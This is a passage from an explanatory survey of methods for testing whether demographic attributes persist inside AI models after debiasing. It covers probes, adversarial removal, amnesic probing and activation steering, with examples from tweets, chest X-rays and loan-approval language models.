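6. Run the same probes on the untreated model. If they can't find the attribute there either, their failure on the treated model says nothing about the mitigation.

Step 4 calls for several kinds of probe because each finds different patterns. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes consistently found information in representations of voice recordings that linear probes missed, especially about the speaker's age. *SHORTKIT-ML* compares 13 detection methods on representations of chest X-rays. Among patients with similar diagnoses in one data set, an average of only 6.6 methods detected sex and 6.3 detected race, and three methods gave a positive result every time.

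Step 6 can also show that a mitigation barely worked. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) describes linear probes trained on image representations before and after debiasing with a method called SFID. SFID lowered the probes' accuracy by less than 1%, leaving it far above chance.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they had fine-tuned to summarize hospital stays. They also trained it to make each patient's recorded race hard to read from the representation of the prompt's last token, which a hospital's software might store for later use. They sampled five racial categories equally, so chance was 20%, and tested the probes on 2,500 records from patients not in the training data. The linear probe scored 20.3% and the nonlinear one 20.6%, and both confidence intervals included 20%.

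This result applies only to the last token, where the nonlinear probe had scored just 23.6% before the treatment, so there was little to remove. Probes given the average over all the prompt's tokens scored between 27% and 33% on the treated model. Another 800 steps of the same training raised the nonlinear probe's score on the last token from 20.6% to 22.8%. A developer who tested only the last token at the best point in training could truthfully report chance-level accuracy, even though race could still be recovered from the same model's other activations.

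### When the training adversary fails

Liu and colleagues used adversarial training, which builds a probe into the training process. While the encoder and a task classifier learn the model's real job, a third component, the adversary, tries to predict the protected attribute from the representation. The adversary learns to reduce its own errors. The encoder learns to help the task classifier and hinder the adversary, by minimizing

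task loss − λ × adversary loss,

where λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to hiding the attribute. In practice, developers often use gradient reversal. Training works by sending corrections backwards through the network, and gradient reversal multiplies the adversary's corrections by −λ before they reach the encoder, which therefore changes in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

If the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, a developer may conclude that the attribute has been removed. Yitong Li, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn, for example, had reported only the adversary's accuracy in their work on private text representations. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether that conclusion was justified.

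Elazar and Goldberg trained small neural networks on tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had originally contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were race, gender and age, each with two categories. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time and the answer to the task would not help predict the tweeter's group. The race labels came from an earlier project that had estimated them from tweeters' locations and words, so they partly measured dialect. Elazar and Goldberg call this an extreme case, in which the language strongly predicts the label.

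During training on the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call an attacker, with the same design and training data as the adversary. The attacker reached 56.0% on 10,000 test tweets, which is too far above 50% to plausibly be luck.

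| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training reduced the signal in every case, but the adversary's score, which stayed around 50%, made the reduction look much larger than it was. The attacker did even better on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, identifying race correctly 59.7% of the time.

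A likely reason is that the adversary has to learn from a representation that keeps changing to defeat it. The encoder only has to beat the current adversary, whereas an attacker can train on a fixed representation for as long as it needs. This may not be the whole explanation, because Elazar and Goldberg saw no improvement when they periodically restarted the adversary or let it train for a while before the encoder responded. They also found that attackers could recover the attributes from the training tweets, so the failure was not limited to new ones. Rare words contributed to the leak because they appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they reveal.

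Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. With five adversaries at once, the attacker's accuracy on the emoji task fell to 54.8%, but with ten the model could no longer learn the task. When the researchers made sentiment correlate with race in the training data, as qualifications might in real hiring records, the attacker scored 60.6% after ordinary adversarial training and up to 69.4% when the adversary was larger. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that separate classifiers could still recover attributes from newer models after adversarial training, although their accuracy usually fell as the adversary's weight increased. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), citing earlier work on language models, notes that training against a nonlinear adversary gives no general protection against other nonlinear probes.

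### Whether the probe works on new people

A year later, Elazar co-wrote a paper questioning part of the original evidence. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an attacker may learn associations that hold only in one sample. For example, if the young people in a data set happen to tweet about a particular television series, its name will predict age in that data set but not in others.

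The team repeated the gender and age experiments, this time with no author appearing in both the training and test data. They then applied the trained attackers to text from other sources. In each pair of figures below, the first is for a model without adversarial training and the second for a model with it.

| Test data | Attacker's accuracy for gender | Attacker's accuracy for age |
|---|---|---|
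| Other authors in the original data set | 56.8% / 53.7% | 67.9% / 53.5% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | 50.9% / 52.6% | not tested |
| Another set of labelled tweets | 51.6% / 50.7% | not tested |
| Blogs | 50.9% / 50.0% | 50.6% / 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% / 49.3% | 51.0% / 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% / 48.3% | 50.3% / 50.2% |

The attackers mostly did no better than guessing outside the original data set. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on quirks of one sample, and that the bias they detected would not affect the model's decisions about new people.

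The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. The team tested an already trained attacker on new text, but someone with labelled blogs could train a new attacker on them, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work. The table also doesn't show that adversarial training succeeded, because the attackers failed on the untreated model too. The team did not retest race, which had produced the highest scores in 2018. The 59.7% result on unseen tweets therefore stands, although those tweets came from the same collection as the originals.

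Elazar and Goldberg showed that an adversary's failure during training is not evidence that the attribute has gone. Barrett and colleagues describe their later results as "orthogonal" to that main finding, and nothing in their paper changes it. They showed that an attacker's success on one data set doesn't establish that the attribute is readable in people generally. A developer who wants to claim either that the attribute has gone or that it is generally readable needs to test fresh probes on new people, preferably from a new source.

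### Probes that pick up something else

A probe's score can be hard to interpret even when the probe is tested on new people. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may rely on features that merely correlate with the attribute, even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

A small example shows how. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, one reflecting a person's gender and the other their profession.

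| Person | Gender number | Profession number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Woman 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Man 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Man 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The gender number alone classifies everyone correctly, since it is positive for women and negative for men. But common training methods produce the dividing line with the widest margin to the nearest cases. If the probe uses only the gender number, Woman 1 and Man 1 are each 1 unit from the line. If it uses the sum of the gender and profession numbers, all four people are 2/√2, or about 1.4 units, away. Training therefore produces a probe that gives profession as much weight as gender.

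A probe can identify a protected attribute from other features that correlate with it, which can make a mitigation look worse than it is. Suppose a developer completely removes the gender number but keeps profession, and 80% of women are in one profession and 80% of men in the other. A probe will still identify gender 80% of the time. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern when they tried to remove information about negation words from a model that judged whether two sentences contradicted each other. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on how strongly negation correlated with contradiction. In the gender example, the 80% score is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the gender number is still there. It does disprove a claim that nobody can recover gender from the representation, because profession is a proxy for gender.

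A probe can also make a mitigation look better than it is. Kumar and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a probe can be exactly as accurate on a representation that still contains the attribute's own features as on one that doesn't. Adversarial training may even lead to the first kind of representation, because those features make the main task easier. In one experiment, a classifier that did not initially rely on negation came to rely on it after several rounds of adversarial training.

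A partial remedy is to train and test the probe only on people with the same true outcome, which in this example is their profession. Profession then can't help the probe, so any remaining accuracy must come from something else. That could still be another feature correlated with the attribute, so this test narrows down the source of the signal but doesn't fully identify it.

### Race in medical images

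*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that neural networks could identify a patient's race from medical scans, though radiologists widely believed that they themselves could not. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images, the models identified Asian, Black and white patients with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98. Models also recognized race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

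The researchers tested several simple explanations, either by trying to predict race from the suspected cue alone or by removing the cue and checking whether the image model could still predict race.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast tissue | Predict race from breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
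| Several factors together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | up to 0.65 |
| Different diseases | Use only X-rays with no recorded abnormality | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Remove detail from the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |

The models could also detect race when the team used images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. In most cases, they predicted race almost as well from one-ninth of the X-ray as from the whole. They still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

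When the researchers trained a model on data in which each racial group had the same mix of diseases, its AUROC was only 0.75, so disease may explain more of the signal than the other tests suggest. Their method of hiding bone may also have left some visible. But no explanation they tested accounted for most of the result.

A test can easily miss a signal. Gichoya and colleagues found that the average brightness of different tissues predicted race no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that other researchers later recovered race from the number of pixels at each shade of grey, with no information about where the pixels were.

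Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognize race, so their results show what images contain rather than what an ordinary diagnostic model stores. More recent studies have probed frozen models. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and doctors' reports without any demographic labels. On 480 chest X-rays balanced by race, sex and age, a linear probe identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, identified race only slightly better than chance, although they had no training for the task.

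*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports linear-probe AUROCs for race of 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78 for three other image models on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues had reached 0.98 on the same collection by training a whole network. Some of the information may have been lost in the frozen models, or it may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. A linear probe's score can't show which is true.

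In the largest of these studies, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients in one New York health system. They trained classifiers on a frozen pathology model's representations of 25 organs. The average AUROC was 0.83 for sex (excluding organs such as the prostate and ovary), 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. Balancing the groups during training lowered these averages by less than 0.02. Results varied widely by organ. For race, the AUROC was 0.79 in skin but 0.53 in the pancreas, so a developer who had tested only pancreatic slides might have concluded that the model barely encoded race.

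Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

### What a score near chance can hide

Suppose a probe scores 52% on two groups of equal size. If it were only guessing, its accuracy on n people would vary from sample to sample with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5 / √n.

Whether 52% is evidence of a leak therefore depends on the number of people in the test.

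| People tested | Standard error | Probability of scoring 52% or more by guessing | 95% interval for the probe's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | about 1 in 9 | 48.9% to 55.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | about 1 in 30,000 | 51.0% to 53.0% |

With 1,000 people, the result could be due to chance, but the true accuracy could also be as high as 55%. With 10,000, the probe has clearly detected a signal. Related cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, which matters for the Twitter experiments because their gender and age data came from only 436 users.

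The average also conceals how the risk is distributed. A probe might have a 52% chance of being right about each person, which would reveal almost nothing about anyone. Or it might identify 4% of people with certainty and guess for the rest, since

0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 50% = 52%.

If guessing is right half the time, a probe with 52% accuracy could be slightly better than chance for everyone, or always right about 4% of people and guessing about the rest. Among 10,000 people, the second case would expose 400 completely. To tell the two apart, a researcher can rank the people in the test set by the probe's confidence and check its accuracy on the top few per cent, choosing the cut-off in advance. With 1,000 people, the top 4% is 40 people. A probe with a 52% chance of being right about each would almost never get all 40 right, so this check can reveal a serious leak even when the overall score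 can't be distinguished from chance.

Elazar and Goldberg found that race was easier to recover from some tweets than from others. They repeated their race experiment ten times and trained an attacker each time. The attackers' average accuracy was below 60%, but at least nine of the ten agreed on 946 of the 10,000 test tweets, and they were right about 776 of those, or 82%. Many of these tweets contained distinctive spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand".

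Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out how much a probe's score falls when only some texts contain a cue. They tested six language models on sentences about gender, race, religion and age. The probes had an AUROC of 1.0 when every sentence named the group, as in "Black person" or "elderly employee", but between 0.67 and 0.73 in the same models when only 30% did.

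The reason is simple if the cues are unmistakable. Pick one random text from each group, and let α be the share of texts with a cue. The probe ranks the pair correctly if at least one text has a cue, and otherwise it can only guess. Neither has one with probability (1 − α)², so the highest possible AUROC is

1 − ½(1 − α)².

For α = 0.3, the limit is 0.755. The measured scores were a little lower because the researchers had only 300 sentences for training and testing. For α = 0.04, the limit is 0.54, even though the probe can identify the attribute with certainty in every text that has a cue. Under Hai and Li's assumptions, a more powerful probe can't exceed this limit, because the other texts contain no information about the attribute. They calculate that a test with 300 sentences can't reliably detect a cue that appears in fewer than about 5% of them. They recommend describing a null result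 in that range as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

When a probe fails to find an attribute, the result puts an upper limit on how well that probe can do, but it can't prove that the attribute is absent. Suppose a probe identifies gender 65% of the time in an untreated model and exactly 50% of the time after a mitigation, in a test on 10,000 new people. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 51%, so this kind of probe, reading this representation, is unlikely to exceed 51% accuracy on similar people. But a probe could reach 51% by identifying 2% of people with certainty and guessing for the rest. Among a million applicants, that would be 20,000 people, and another kind of probe might identify more.

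## Finding out whether a model uses the information that remains

A probe can show that an attribute is readable inside a model, but the model's later layers may not use it. A model can produce the same even-handed output whether the attribute is absent from the representation, present but unused, or present and cancelled. When it is cancelled, one part of the model uses it in the decision and a later part reverses the effect.

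Suppose three models each score loan applicants in two steps and approve anyone with a final score of at least 60. One applicant, whose finances are worth 70 points, belongs to a group coded 1. Everyone outside that group is coded 0.

| | Absent | Present but unused | Present and cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the first step | 70 | 70, plus the code | 50 (a 20-point penalty), plus the code |
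| Second step | Keeps the score | Keeps the score | Adds 20 × code |
| Final score | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Can a probe find the group between the steps? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final score if someone sets the code to 0 between the steps | No code to change | 70 | 50 |

All three models approve the applicant and would approve the same person with the code 0, so a matched-pair test can't distinguish them. A probe can identify the model that lacks the attribute. To distinguish the other two, a researcher has to change the code between the steps and check whether the score changes. In the cancelling model, deleting the code at that point removes the correction but leaves the penalty, so a change that looks like a fairness measure turns an approval into a rejection. Deleting the code before the first step would do no harm, since the model would then apply neither the penalty nor the correction.

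### Race in chest X-ray models

Gichoya and colleagues found that a new final layer trained on top of a frozen disease-detection model could predict race, and they warned that such models might use race in their diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that this test can't show whether the models do use it.

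A new final layer can recover information that a model doesn't use. Suppose a model stores two numbers for each coloured shape. Their sum determines the shape's colour, and their difference determines whether it is a cross or a circle. A model trained to recognize colour needs both numbers, so a new final layer can use them to recognize shape perfectly, even though shape plays no part in the colour decision. The new layer's success therefore doesn't show whether the model uses shape, although failure would have been evidence that it doesn't.

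Glocker and colleagues then ran the race test on four frozen networks. The table shows AUROCs for identifying each group in the CheXpert collection.

| What the network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

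The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned to use race in diagnosis. Yet a probe predicted race from its features as well as from the disease model's. Even a network with random weights preserved some of the signal. A probe's success on the disease model is therefore weak evidence of what that model learned to do.

The first of the team's three other approaches was to resample the test data. Earlier work had found that models wrongly labelled Black patients as having no disease more often than other patients. With the threshold set to give an overall error rate of 20%, Glocker and colleagues found rates for Black patients of 23% in CheXpert and 25% in a second collection, MIMIC-CXR. But the racial groups differed in age and in how common each disease was. When the researchers redrew the test sets to balance these factors, the rates fell to 20%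 and 21%, so most of this gap came from the mix of patients in the test data. A gap in detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. In the resampled CheXpert data, the model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

They also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. If knowing a patient's race helped with diagnosis, adding race labels should have improved diagnostic accuracy, but accuracy barely changed. The joint network identified race much better than a probe on the original model could, by about 0.17 in AUROC, so the labels had added racial information rather than repeating what the original model already contained.

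Finally, they inspected the directions along which the representations varied most. In the original model, the main direction separated sick patients from healthy ones, and the racial groups largely overlapped along it. In the joint network, sex, disease and race mostly lay along different directions. But the final scores for pleural effusion were still distributed differently for Black patients.

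Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they warn that their methods could miss a weak link. Resampling also can't correct wrong labels, which would be a problem if doctors had systematically misdiagnosed one group. None of these tests changed the racial information inside a model to see whether the diagnosis changed, so they don't establish whether the models used that information.

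### Deleting information and watching the task

Amnesic probing does make such a change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed the method and applied it to BERT, a language model trained to predict words. It has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property from the representation.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relied on.
3. Repeat with new probes until none does appreciably better than the chance baseline.
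4. Pass the edited representation to the rest of the model and measure how well it performs its usual task.

If performance falls after an edit removes a property from a model's representation, the model may have been using that property, but there are two other possible explanations. Removing a large part of a representation can hurt performance whatever that part contains, so researchers compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. The edit might also have deleted other information that correlates with the property. To check this, they supplied the property again as an extra input, retrained the last layer and tested whether performance recovered.

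Before any edit, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time when the word was visible in its input.

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion (chance) | Word accuracy after random deletion | Word accuracy after deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 93.8% | 94.2% |
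| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Deleting part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than random deletion did, and accuracy recovered when the researchers supplied the information again. A probe could also easily find phrase boundaries, but deleting them did not reduce accuracy, so they were present but unused at that point in the model. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with importance to the task, though six is too few to rule out a relationship.

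The random control matters most when an edit is large. Deleting each word's grammatical role from BERT required removing 738 of its 768 directions. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%. Without that comparison, a reader would attribute nearly all of the drop to the loss of grammatical information.

Information that is unused in one layer may have mattered in an earlier one. When BERT had to predict hidden words, deleting phrase boundaries from its middle layers reduced accuracy. The deletion may also be incomplete, because it removes only what linear probes can find. When Elazar and colleagues deleted parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy, because those layers had largely rebuilt the information from what was left. If deleting an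 attribute has no effect on a model's decisions, an auditor therefore needs to check whether later layers have recovered it.

With a protected attribute, the auditor would compare overall accuracy and the decisions for each group before and after the deletion. The auditor should repeat the test at several layers because, in the loan example, deleting the code before the first step would not reveal the hidden penalty. The auditor could also change the stored value instead of deleting it, for example by making a woman's representation resemble a man's. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) uses this approach to study grammar.

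### Comparing features for the task with features for the attribute

Researchers can also check whether the parts of a representation that respond to an attribute are the parts that affect the decision. Shan and Mueller (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a representation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize.

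They asked the language model Gemma-2-9B to match names with a race or gender, a task that requires recognizing the attribute. They also asked it to match occupations with a race or gender, where any consistent pattern is a stereotype. They then ranked features in two ways. One ranking used the correlation between a feature's activity and a group. The other used the feature's effect on the answer, approximated from

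effect = log P(answer with the feature) − log P(answer with the feature set to zero).

A feature can correlate strongly with gender but have no effect on the answer, which means the model doesn't use it for that task. When Shan and Mueller set the features with the largest effects to zero, racial and gender stereotypes about occupations weakened, but the model could still recognize names. In one case, the measure of stereotyping fell by 6% and accuracy on names rose slightly. The reduction is modest, but it shows that a model's recognition of a group can be partly separate from its stereotyping of that group. For stereotypes about education, however, setting the features with the largest effects to zero increased the bias.

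### Steering a mortgage model

If using activation steering to add a vector that represents race changes a model's decision, this suggests that the decision can depend on race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used this method in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* on a model that appeared to treat Black and White mortgage applicants equally.

Researchers created 1,500 pairs of fictitious loan applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score, county and loan details, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. They gave the applications to a version of Gemma-3-12B tuned to follow instructions, and allowed it only to approve or deny each one.

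The model approved 27.27% of White-named applications and 27.13% of Black-named ones. In 12 pairs it approved only the White-named application, and in 10 only the Black-named one. The 95% interval for the gap is about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so the model would pass an equivalence test with a 1-point margin. This is good evidence of equal treatment, at least for these names and this prompt.

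The researchers then compared the model's representations of the two applications in each pair at the final token, where it makes its decision. For each layer l, they calculated the average difference across all N pairs:

μₗ = (1/N) × Σ (h_Black − h_White),

where h is the representation of an application at that layer. The length of this vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last, then collapsed to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies racial information and then suppresses it before answering.

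To test whether this information could affect decisions, they added the vector back in:

new h = h + d × α × μₗ.

Here α sets the strength of the push, from 0 to 40, and d sets its direction. Setting d to +1 moves an application towards the Black-named average, and −1 moves it towards the White-named average. The experiment used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 of the White-named applications and 31 of the Black-named ones.

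Pushing the 32 approved White-named applications towards the Black-named average at full strength in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of them into denials. The same push in early or late layers had little effect, so the large difference in the late layers might have been just noise. To test this, the researchers added the vector from layer 46 at layer 24, where it reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10.

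Pushing Black-named applications towards the White-named average was much less effective than the reverse, and no combination turned many denials into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann see this as a hidden directional bias that an output test would miss.

They also ran a placebo test with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the main result was not due to name changes in general.

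Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, treated the groups about equally, and in both the internal difference grew across the layers. Steering reversed decisions in Qwen but did not reliably do so in Llama. In Qwen, it worked best on approved applications with Black-associated names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma.

Tripathy and Buckmann also found that light retraining or altered instructions could make Gemma favour applicants with White-sounding names, even when the instructions did not mention race.

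### How much the steering result proves

The growth and collapse of the vector are weaker evidence than they appear, because the scale of the whole representation can change from layer to layer. The racial difference was about 1% of the representation's size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of the growth between those layers was a change of scale, and the collapse may be too. The researchers also compared the directions of paired representations, which don't depend on scale. The directions were almost the same throughout, but slightly less similar in the last layer, which is hard to reconcile with the model erasing the difference there.

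Another problem is the strength of the steering. At a strength of 40, a vector 1% the size of the representation shifts it by about 40% of its size. Adding the vector once would roughly reproduce the average effect of changing the name on the representation, and in the matched pairs, changing the name has almost no effect on approval. A shift up to 40 times as large can change the decision, but an ordinary application may never put the model in that state.

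A small example from Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, shows how this can mislead. A tiny network stores four numbers for each case. Class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and Class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄),

which is zero for all four cases. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first Class B case gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's value rises to 0.5. The network now classifies the case as A, entirely because of a unit that is inactive in every natural case. A researcher would conclude that the vector captures how the network recognizes Class A, although the network never recognizes it that way by itself.

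Grant and colleagues found that several common methods, including adding an average difference, move real models outside their usual range of representations. They stress that this is often harmless, for example when later layers ignore the change. The Llama result shows that it can also do harm. In the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of less than 50%, so steering had partly broken its ability to follow the prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that Llama's smaller size may be the reason and caution against treating the result as evidence of robustness.

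One remedy is to steer only through representations that the model reaches naturally. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) contrasts this with the usual method of steering in a straight line. A simpler check would be to compare the smallest steering change that alters a decision with the natural variation among applications, and to report both.

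The placebo test is weaker evidence than it could be because the same-race vectors were shorter than the racial vector. Multiplying a shorter vector by the same α produces a smaller change, so these vectors might have reversed fewer decisions for that reason alone. Scaling them to the racial vector's length would make the comparison fair. The test with the layer-46 vector has the same problem. That vector was longer than layer 24's own, so it may have worked at a lower α simply because each unit of α added more.

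The sample of 32 approvals is small, but chance can't explain the main result. If all 32 reverse, the 95% interval for the true reversal rate among similar applications starts at about 89%. The sample is weaker evidence about other kinds of application or about why the effect is asymmetric. The model denied nearly three-quarters of all applications, and many of those may have been so far from the borderline that even a strong push would not produce an approval. Tripathy and Buckmann did not compare approvals and denials that were equally close to the borderline.

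They also searched four layers with sparse autoencoders and found no feature that clearly represented race. They suggest that race may be spread across many features, or that the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small to isolate it. Either is possible, but the vector could also contain other associations with the names, such as social class. The comparison with same-race names makes it unlikely that the vector reflects only the quirks of individual names, but it doesn't establish that race itself affects the decision.

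The experiments show that racial or closely related information is present in Gemma and that exaggerating it can change decisions, but not whether the model normally leaves this information unused or cancels its effect. To find out, a researcher could remove the difference between groups at one layer at a time and see whether a gap opens between their approval rates. A gap would suggest that the model normally cancels the effect.

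It is also unclear whether instruction tuning teaches a model to suppress such information. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that late layers weaken a signal associating some people in images with women. The gender associations were similar before and after instruction tuning, so they appear to come from pre-training. Tuning doesn't always hide an existing bias, however. Wang and colleagues found that post-training made hiring models more sensitive to race, gender and disability, and they link the uneven effects partly to changes in how the models encode these attributes.

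### How competent a model represents someone to be

Tripathy and Buckmann measured the difference between racial groups in general. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured something more specific, namely how strongly a model represents a person as an expert. They averaged a model's representations of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences a beginner might write. The result is a vector, e. A person's expertise score is the position of the model's representation, h, along that vector:

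E = h · e / ‖e‖,

where ‖e‖ is the length of e.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Gemma-2 on 2,000 work-related questions from 20 occupations. After each question, they added a statement about the user, such as "I'm a woman". They compared the expertise score with the reading level of the model's answer, calculated from word length, sentence length and the share of uncommon words. Steering Gemma-2-9B or Llama towards expertise raised the reading level, so the two measures were connected.

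The smaller Gemma model gave higher expertise scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian ones. The larger one gave higher scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Reading levels varied by income but hardly by race or gender. Stating the user's occupation often narrowed the differences in both measures.

Some of this contrast may come from the measures used. Reading level is a crude and noisy summary of an answer, and it would miss an answer with simpler content but equally long words. A difference inside the model that doesn't show up in the reading level could still affect the answer in some other way.

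The evidence from a second task, hiring, is weaker and doesn't clearly show a hidden bias. Fuentes and Mueller gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. Steering raised the smaller Gemma model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6% in one direction and lowered it to 24.8% in the other. Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Fuentes and Mueller write in the main text that the internal signals did differ, but their appendix reports no significant differences in expertise scores. For the smaller Gemma model, the group averages ranged from 34.91 to 35.07.

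The Llama results also show that steering can change a model's decisions without proving that the model uses the same information when it isn't steered. Pushing Llama away from expertise lowered its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. But without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so the expertise vector did not explain those decisions.

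### Whether unused information is a risk

One view is that unused information is harmless because only decisions affect people. Glocker and colleagues' results support this view. If a network trained on everyday photographs encodes enough to identify race in an X-ray, a rule against encoding race would exclude almost any useful image model. Removing the information can also cause problems. A language model may need to recognize that a name is usually a woman's, and Glocker and colleagues note that some methods for making decisions fairer need information about group membership. Tripathy and Buckmann accept that such information may have legitimate uses and leave open whether eliminating it would be best.

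The opposing view is that suppressed information remains a risk because developers rarely leave a model unchanged. Orgad and colleagues found direct evidence for this when they retrained only the final layer and most of the gender bias returned. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that language models' original biases also persist when developers adapt the models with prompts. In a task about which person a pronoun refers to, the correlation between gender bias before and after adaptation was at least 0.94, and none of the prompt-based remedies they tried worked consistently. But they studied biases that were measurable before adaptation, so their results don't show how often a hidden bias emerges.

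Tripathy and Buckmann's retraining result has a similar limitation. They retrained the model to produce a racial gap, which shows that someone could create one deliberately. That matters for security, but ordinary retraining for another purpose might not have the same effect. A model with no racial information in its representation might also learn to discriminate from the names. To find out how much easier the stored information makes this, a researcher could give the same retraining to two versions of a model, one with the information and one without, and measure how quickly a gap appears in each. Tripathy and Buckmann did not make this comparison.

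One proposal is for regulators to consider requiring companies to show that adding demographic vectors to a model's internal representations doesn't systematically change its decisions. The test would need to limit the length of these vectors, since a long enough vector can disrupt almost any model. It would also need to compare their effect with that of vectors of the same length that are unrelated to the attribute.

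How much the stored information matters depends largely on what will happen to the model. If a hospital uses a fixed model for one diagnosis, the model's error rates for each group are more informative than whether a probe can detect the attribute. If a company releases a model for others to retrain, equal decisions today give much less assurance of equal decisions later, so each new version needs its own output tests. The risk is greater if the model uses the attribute but cancels its effect, because a change that weakens the correction could let the attribute affect decisions. If the model never uses the attribute, retraining or a new prompt would first have to connect it to the decisions.

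## Erasing the attribute from a representation

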